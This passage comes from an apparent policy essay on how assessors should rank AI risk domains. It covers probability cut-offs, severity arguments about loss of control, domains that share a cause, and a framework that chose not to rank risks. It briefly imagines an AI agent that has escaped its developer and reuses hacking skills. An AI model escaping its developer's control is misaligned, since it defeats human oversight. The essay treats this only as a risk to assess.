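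It doesn't justify a hidden cut-off, or one that depends on probability alone. The UK's old threshold for accidents, 1 in 20,000 over five years, would have kept all six outcomes in the example, while the 0.1% line removed 80% of B's expected harm. Someone who saw only the final ranking couldn't tell which rule the assessors had used. A better rule would drop outcomes that add little to total expected harm. With a cut-off of 10 expected deaths, only B's smallest outcome would be dropped. To guard against invented catastrophes, assessors could require a written account of how each scenario could happen, have outside reviewers look for flaws in it, and publish a list of the scenarios they rejected.

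Some advocates want severity to decide the ranking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a security priority. That is hard to dispute, since a 5% chance of 5 million deaths is 250,000 expected deaths, and almost any method would put a risk that large at the top. But people who rank loss of control lower mostly think the probability is far below 5%, so persuading them requires an argument about probability.

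### Domains that share a cause

Scoring domains separately is more likely to mislead for AI than for floods and power cuts, because one model can change several domains at once. A model that makes cyberattacks easier may also make biological attacks easier, and an agent that has escaped its developer could use the same hacking skills that AISI measured on Zero Energy. AISI's result is therefore evidence about both cyberattack and loss of control, and an assessor who counts it under only one will underestimate its importance.

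Combinations of risks are also more manageable for AI domains than for national registers. The UK register has about 4,000 pairs of risks, while the four domains in the EU's code make six pairs, the five Australian threats make ten, and the 24 risks in the Delphi study make 276. But estimates of how domains interact would be guesses based on other guesses, and could make an uncertain ranking even less reliable. Assessors could start more modestly by noting every domain that each new model or incident affects. They would also have to avoid counting shared harm twice.

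### Whether to rank at all

In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a framework for UK policymakers, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) chose not to quantify AI risks or compare them with one another. They traced how risks arise when developers design and train a system, when people first use it, and as it spreads through society. They then looked for policies that would reduce many risks at once, such as reporting incidents or sharing information about models with regulators.

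This is attractive, and it resembles the UK's reliance on generic capabilities. It also suits AI because, unlike with floods, the developer controls the source of the danger. A company can reduce the risk in several domains at once by delaying a model, limiting who may use it or deciding not to build it. The likelihood an assessor estimates therefore depends partly on what the company does after reading the assessment, just as the likelihood of SAGE's worst case depended on what ministers did.

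But general measures don't use up the whole budget, and a team with time to test only two domains before a release still has to choose which two. Janjeva and colleagues accept that people disagree about which AI risks deserve priority, and warn that without clarity the loudest voices, often in industry, will shape the agenda. Leaving out a comparison of domains doesn't prevent that, because somebody still decides which ones to test, and without a written ranking outsiders have nothing to check the decision against.
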